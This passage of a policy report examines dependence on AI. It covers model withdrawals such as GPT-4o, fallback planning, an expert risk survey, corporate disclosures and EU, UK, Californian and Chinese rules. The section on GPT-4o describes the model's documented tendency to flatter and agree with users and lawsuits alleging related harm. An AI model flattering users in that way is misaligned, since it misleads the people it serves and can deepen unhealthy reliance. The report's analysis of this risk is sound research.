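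People pressed for the models' return even though they had barely used them. The heads of American technology companies, including Nvidia and Adobe, were talking to the government in the hope of restoring access, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters. They argued that the ban weakened defences against cyberattacks. So pressure to keep a model in service can come from what people expect it to do as well as from dependence on it.

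### How foreign governments reacted

Officials abroad worried less about losing Fable 5 than about a government's power to take it away. Tom's Hardware reports that many leaders concluded they needed alternatives, since a government could block access to the latest AI whenever it liked. In Britain, the member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, according to Fortune (2026). His complaint was about vulnerability and is not evidence that patients were harmed, since a hospital is unlikely to have relied for its care on a model released that Tuesday.

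According to Fortune, some governments were reducing their dependence on American technology before the June order. The European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant because of concerns about personal data, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public services off Microsoft's systems.

Replacing an AI model is harder than replacing a search engine. Fortune reports that France's Mistral is the only European company close to competing with the leading American ones, and that its models lag behind theirs. It adds that high energy costs and a shortage of capital have slowed data centre construction in Europe. A government that moved everything to a European model would protect itself from an order from Washington, but its staff would have to use a weaker model.

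It could instead use American models for most work and keep a European one ready for the tasks that can't stop. It would then rely on the weaker model only during an interruption, though it would have to keep testing a system it hardly used. The June order might not have justified even this expense, because other American models were still available. An order covering every American company would be far more serious, but nobody can estimate how likely that is from a single case.

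### GPT-4o

The longest-running dispute over withdrawing a model was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. For more than a year, it was the model most people used when they opened ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most users' menus with almost no notice.

Many people protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some missed its warm manner and described the removal as the loss of a friend. Others had built their work around it and found that their instructions no longer gave the same results. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and it returned within a week. Altman wrote that some people seemed more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake.

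GPT-4o then remained available for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, which it did on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users that month, and 0.1% of them would be about 900,000 people. Only paying users could choose GPT-4o, so the share among people who had the choice was higher. If one user in 20 paid, about 2% of paying users were choosing it each day. It is unknown how many of them were attached to it and how many just preferred its writing.

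### Did attachment protect a flawed model?

GPT-4o had a known tendency to flatter people and agree with them. An update in April 2025 made this so much worse that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that the new model gave flattering replies less than 6% of the time on prompts designed to draw them out, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. In August, the company restored GPT-4o even though it had done worse than its replacement on the company's own test. People later sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. The company disputes these claims.

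This sequence fits the claim that attachment can make a flawed model harder to withdraw. Some users may even have been attached to the flaw itself. Sharma and colleagues found with Claude that people tend to rate conversations highly when the chatbot confirms what they already believe.

However, OpenAI had reasons to restore GPT-4o that were unrelated to attachment. On launch day, a fault in the system that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer made the new model seem less capable than it was. Paying users also complained about message limits, and businesses wanted time to adapt. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, so it could restore the model without overruling a safety decision.

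Two comparisons help separate these explanations. OpenAI retired three other models, including GPT-4.1, from ChatGPT on the same day in February as GPT-4o, and they attracted far less protest. Businesses and programmers used those models too, so the inconvenience of changing models can't fully explain the reaction to GPT-4o. When OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, users had mostly complained about the flattery, perhaps because the change was sudden and they'd had only a few days to get used to it.

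Attachment probably helped delay GPT-4o's retirement but did not prevent it. The delay could have prolonged any harm the model was doing, but it could also have given people time to adjust, and no study has compared the harm with the benefit. We also do not know what OpenAI would have done in August if it had been withdrawing GPT-4o because it was dangerous.

Users' attachment to an old model can also shape its replacement. About a week after the protests began, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said its tests showed no increase in flattery. A company that wants users to accept a new model has a reason to copy what they loved about the old one, but it has to be careful not to copy the flattery too.

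In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This reduced the risk without removing GPT-4o. Some users objected to this too, because the replies they got when they were most vulnerable no longer sounded like the chatbot they knew.

### Which fallbacks would have worked

The best fallback depends on what has failed. Another AI service is usually the easiest fallback to arrange, and the table shows where it would have helped.

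| Event | Another model from the same company | Another company's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude outage, 3 September | Possibly a smaller one | ChatGPT until 7:43 a.m., but not Grok |
| OpenAI outage, 23 July | Probably not | Yes, unless it used the same supplier |
| OpenAI outage, 25 July | Probably not | Yes |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Removal of GPT-4o | For most work | For most work |

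Anthropic described its list of affected models on 3 September as exhaustive, and its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models were not on it. Software that could switch to one of them may therefore have kept working. A smaller model might be good enough to sort invoices even if it writes poor reports.

In every one of these cases, an office that ran a downloaded model on its own computers could still have used it for ordinary tasks, because the model doesn't depend on an outside data centre and the supplier can't remove it. But the office has to buy suitable computers, keep someone who can maintain them and accept a model that is probably weaker than the best ones.

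The length of an interruption matters as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office's AI answers 60 client questions an hour, and its staff can answer 15 an hour without it. After a three-hour outage, 135 questions are waiting. If the restored AI can handle 90 an hour, it clears the backlog in four and a half hours while keeping up with new questions. The office loses some time and annoys some clients, but it could reasonably decide it needs no fallback for this work.

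If the same office had no AI for the 12 working days between the June order and Fable 5's return, 4,320 questions would be waiting at the end, and the AI would take another 18 working days to clear them. By then many clients would have gone elsewhere. A monthly report can often wait three hours, but an answer about a tax deadline the next day can't, so an office needs to know how long each task can wait and prepare for interruptions longer than that.

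A fallback also has to work when the main service fails. Ticong suggests that companies test theirs by temporarily removing their main model and seeing whether employees can finish the same task with the backup, without asking for new passwords, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. The test would reveal problems such as an unpaid backup account or a backup that can't open the office's files.

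A drill that only simulates an outage of the main service would not reveal a weakness it shares with the backup, because the backup keeps working normally. To prepare for an outage like the one on the morning of 3 September, a company would have to turn off both services at once and see what its staff can do. It should also run some old work through the backup and check the results, because a model that responds promptly but misclassifies expenses could do more damage than having no model.

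OpenAI promised a similar exercise after the failure of 23 July. It planned to spread more of its services across several regions and to practise recovering from losing a region. Customers can't do this themselves because they don't control where OpenAI runs its models, but they could ask for the results of such tests before signing a contract.

None of these measures would have replaced GPT-4o for someone who thought of it as a friend. Another model could write their emails, but they objected to its different manner. Advance notice would probably have helped more. The two weeks that OpenAI gave in 2026 at least let people save their conversations and say goodbye, though Kirk and colleagues found that sadness rose most in the last week before people lost daily access to a chatbot. It might be gentler to reduce access over several months and encourage people to spend the time with friends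 or a counsellor. A company could test this by assigning some users to a gradual withdrawal and others to a fixed date.

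## How experts, companies and regulators treat the risk

Experts recognise dependence on AI as a risk, but rank overreliance near the bottom of a long list of risks by severity. Few of the world's largest companies mention it publicly. European law addresses automation bias and banks' dependence on technology suppliers, while California and China have focused on companion chatbots. None of the rules described here requires employers to make sure staff keep practising working without AI.

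### How 272 experts rated dependence

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The researchers held three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three.

Two of the study's 24 risks concern dependence. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who trust AI too much or come to depend on it, emotionally or materially. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand key decisions to AI and end up powerless or less able to think. Both categories are broad. The first includes a lonely person attached to a chatbot and a doctor who follows bad advice in an emergency, so an expert worried about only one of these problems still had to give a single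 rating for both.

Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well, with 111 claiming relevant expertise on overreliance and 127 on loss of agency. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

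Overreliance ranked 20th out of 24 risks for expected severity, but eighth when the researchers asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The researchers suggest that people may be more easily alarmed by risks outside their own field, or that experts care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture. The scale covered ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not skills, learning or relationships. If a million accountants forgot how to write a report, the scale would measure only the consequences, such as the money their clients lost.

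A risk can also rank low because of a small difference in score. The five most severe risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, and scores generally clustered around "substantial", the middle level.

On average, experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for each of the 24 risks, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10% with those precautions. Neither dependence risk was among them, so the average estimate for each of the two was roughly 5% to 10%.

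Nothing in the experiments, outages or workplace records on dependence suggests harm on that scale within five years. The estimates are averages, so a few very worried experts can raise them a lot. If nine experts put the chance at 1% and one put it at 50%, the average would be about 6%. The researchers also warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. In earlier studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

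### Where the experts disagreed

The experts differed most over how likely catastrophic harm was, and their written comments show that they also had different ideas of what the harm would be. One pointed out that one lawyer's invented citations could easily cost $10,000, so some damage was already certain. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people could not "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong. The accounts office has the same problem on a far smaller scale, because a shutdown there would be costly.

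The experts also disagreed about who should act. One thought that companies using AI had reasons to ignore measures that reduce overreliance, and would be to blame if they ignored them. Another held users mainly responsible for their own loss of agency. But for most of the 24 risks, the experts gave the greatest responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable.

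MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that aviation and medicine have the same division between the people at risk and those responsible for preventing harm. Passengers can't inspect an engine, so manufacturers and regulators have to prevent crashes, and mandatory standards and liability laws give them strong reasons to do so. Similar standards and laws for AI are new or missing.

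### Does the public worry more than experts do?

Cognitive dependency came second among 20 possible harms in Anthropic's survey of Americans, while overreliance came eighth among the experts' top concerns. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), followed by concentration of power (24%).

Much of this difference could come from how the researchers asked the question. Americans could mark as many harms as they liked, but experts could choose only three. If every expert had been worried about overreliance but thought three other risks were worse, none would have chosen it. The experts also considered only a five-year period, which leaves out most of the harm a parent might fear for a child now starting school. Some of what pollsters call cognitive dependency would fall under another of the experts' categories, loss of human agency.

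To find out whether the public and experts really disagree, researchers would have to give both groups the same list, the same number of choices and the same time period.

### Do AI researchers overlook deskilling and addiction?

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI companies and technical researchers have neglected deskilling and addiction. They searched documents from 2022 to 2025 about seven families of AI models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, for words related to different risks. Discrimination, harmful content and malicious use came up from early on, but effects on users' thinking and mental health received much less attention.

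They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for this neglect:

- The law already requires companies to deal with some other harms, such as discrimination.
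- Companies profit from making their products trustworthy and comfortable to use, but not from encouraging people to use them less.
- Harmful text or images are easier to identify than a gradual decline in someone's thinking.
- Researchers favour problems on which they can make quick progress.
- Universities tend to follow the industry's research agenda.

The people who compiled the list say it relies heavily on their own perception, but the point about identifying harm is convincing. A tester can find instructions for making a weapon in a single reply, but to find out whether a user has forgotten how to write, someone has to test the user, perhaps months later.

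Their search covers only part of the relevant research. Much of the work on reliance and learning comes from medicine, education, economics and psychology, whose researchers usually publish elsewhere. A keyword search can also miss papers that use other terms, such as "sycophancy", for a closely related problem.

AI companies have done some of this research themselves. OpenAI helped run the four-week trial of ChatGPT and loneliness. Anthropic's researchers tested how AI affects programmers' learning and looked for signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

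The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers dependence on AI in a section on human autonomy. It describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. It also reports that a small share of companion app users show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact.

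Chalkidis and Søgaard's evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that the main technical conferences have published very little on the subject. This could still matter, because developers look to those conferences for methods to build into their models. But whether the effort is too small depends on how much harm dependence does and how far further research would reduce that harm, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

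### What the largest companies disclose

*Unmitigated?*, by several of the researchers who ran the Delphi study, looked for the same 24 risks in the public documents of 200 companies. The companies were the world's 100 largest by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers used a language model to classify passages from 539 documents and checked its classifications.

| Risk | Mentioned by the 100 largest companies | Estimate for the 1,000 largest |
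| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% |
| Concentration of power | 0% | 0% |

About a third of the 100 largest companies mentioned no AI risk. In the industries that experts had judged extremely vulnerable to overreliance, 13% of the largest companies mentioned it, compared with 2% in moderately vulnerable industries. All four companies that mentioned loss of human agency were in the information industry, which includes software, telecommunications and publishing.

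The researchers counted any public recognition of a risk, whether or not the company described a response, so these figures don't measure what companies do. A bank could warn about overreliance in its annual report without acting on it, and a bank that tests its staff every month might not be counted because it never mentioned the risk. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported taking some precautions against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk each precaution addressed. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had publicly traded shares when the researchers chose the companies in December 2025.

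Requiring companies to disclose a risk can change what they do. One study found that British companies that had to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Dependence is harder to report than emissions, which companies can measure in tonnes. A useful report on dependence might include how many planted errors employees caught, or how much work they completed during a day without AI. Investors and regulators would learn very little from a sentence acknowledging that overreliance is a risk.

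### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written guidance on reliance for their models. Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 document describing how Claude should behave, says Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. If the person has said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude can also comfort someone who relies on it for emotional support, while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

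The constitution also accepts that people may trust an AI without checking it, as they trust a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the AI is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. This is close to what researchers mean by appropriate reliance.

This guidance will often be hard for Claude to apply. An accountant who asks for a monthly report would probably say they approve of the arrangement, and Claude can't tell from the request that they are the only person left in the office who could write one. The harm comes from hundreds of reasonable requests, so no single reply would look wrong.

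OpenAI's guidance has dealt more with emotional dependence. In a section added to its Model Spec in October 2025, OpenAI told its models to support users' connections with other people and to avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It has since reorganised the document.

Both documents describe what a company intends, and the company can change them at any time. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied took place before Anthropic published its constitution, so their results can't show whether it has helped. Anthropic could repeat the analysis on newer conversations, but it would need to account for changes in who uses Claude and what they discuss.

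### The EU's rule on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it. High-risk uses include marking exams, choosing job applicants and deciding who gets a loan. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

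According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the EU has postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates. It did so partly because European standards bodies had twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that would help developers comply. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.

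Once Article 14 applies, its effect will depend on how developers interpret it. Making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since flawed advice lowered scores in the Pakistani trial even among physicians trained in AI. A stricter rule could require developers to show that typical users catch a certain share of errors in a realistic test.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This helps if the two people tend to make different mistakes, but not if both accept the system's match without checking it.

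Article 14 also doesn't cover most everyday reliance on AI. An accounts office that uses AI to write monthly reports would not normally be using a high-risk system, though it would be if it used AI to choose between job applicants. Even for high-risk systems, the law doesn't specify how staff should stay competent after AI has done most of the work for years. It requires a way to stop the system, but lists backup plans only as one possible way to make it robust.

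### Rules for banks and their suppliers

Financial rules come closer to requiring a fallback. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. These companies must keep a register of their technology suppliers and consider whether a new contract would make them too dependent on one company. They also need an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. At least once a year, they must test their plans for working through a disruption.

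The law also lets European regulators supervise suppliers that many financial companies depend on. In November 2025, they named the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Supervising the cloud companies could indirectly protect a bank that uses an AI model running on their computers, but it would not cover a fault in the model itself.

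Britain has a similar system, under which the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" to the financial sector. Designated companies must test how they would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to regulators. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026.

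Both sets of rules deal mainly with services that fail or become unavailable. They are less useful against an AI system that keeps running but misjudges loan applications. They also don't cover accounts offices, hospitals or schools, although some of those have their own rules. An exit plan also can't create alternatives, so if only a few companies make good enough models, every bank may plan to switch to the same one.

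### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must tell users that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. It must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

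These rules address deception and suicide more than dependence. Adults get no reminders to take a break, and most people who are attached to a chatbot already know that it isn't human. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take steps against features that reward users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The law also excludes chatbots used only for customer service and some video game chatbots.

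In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and engages people emotionally. The rules would bar companies from designing such AI with the goal of replacing social contact or creating addiction. Companies would also have to look for signs of emotional dependence, step in when a user seemed addicted, and remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use.

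The draft also required companies to give notice before withdrawing a service, and GPT-4o's users had no such notice in August 2025. But the draft did not include a way for companies to tell addiction from heavy use, which even researchers find difficult. To look for dependence, a company would also have to monitor people's most private conversations. A false alarm could distress someone using a chatbot to get through a bad week.

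Neither set of rules deals with lost skills. California's law does not cover a chatbot that is only a homework tool, even if a student has it write every essay, and a reminder to take a break would not help that student learn to write.

### Did public concern lead to these measures?

The European rules predate the recent rise in public concern, so they were not a response to it. The European Commission proposed the financial law in 2020, and its first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, already contained the clause on automation bias. Americans' concern did not jump until 2023. Both laws more likely came from worries about automation and cloud computing among officials and researchers.

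Public pressure is a more plausible cause of California's law, but it seems to have been a response to particular deaths. One prominent supporter was a mother who had sued the company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. This could explain why the law deals with suicide and children but not with adults who stop thinking for themselves, even though about half of Americans told pollsters they worried about that kind of dependence.

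Companies' motives are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI added its guidance on emotional reliance two months after the parents of another teenager sued it. The company may have been responding to the lawsuit, its own research, news coverage or users' complaints. Internal records from before and after the lawsuit could show which of these its staff discussed when they decided to act.

Researchers could compare American states to see whether public concern about dependence on AI affects laws. They would need to ask people in each state the same questions every year, then check whether lawmakers acted sooner where concern had risen most. They would also have to account for which party was in power, how much companies spent on lobbying and whether a local tragedy had been in the news. Records of debates could show whether lawmakers mentioned dependence or had other reasons for supporting a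 bill.

A law that public concern helped to pass might not protect anyone. Researchers could test this by measuring how much time people spend with companion chatbots, and how lonely they are, before and after a state requires reminders, then comparing the changes with those in states that don't require them.
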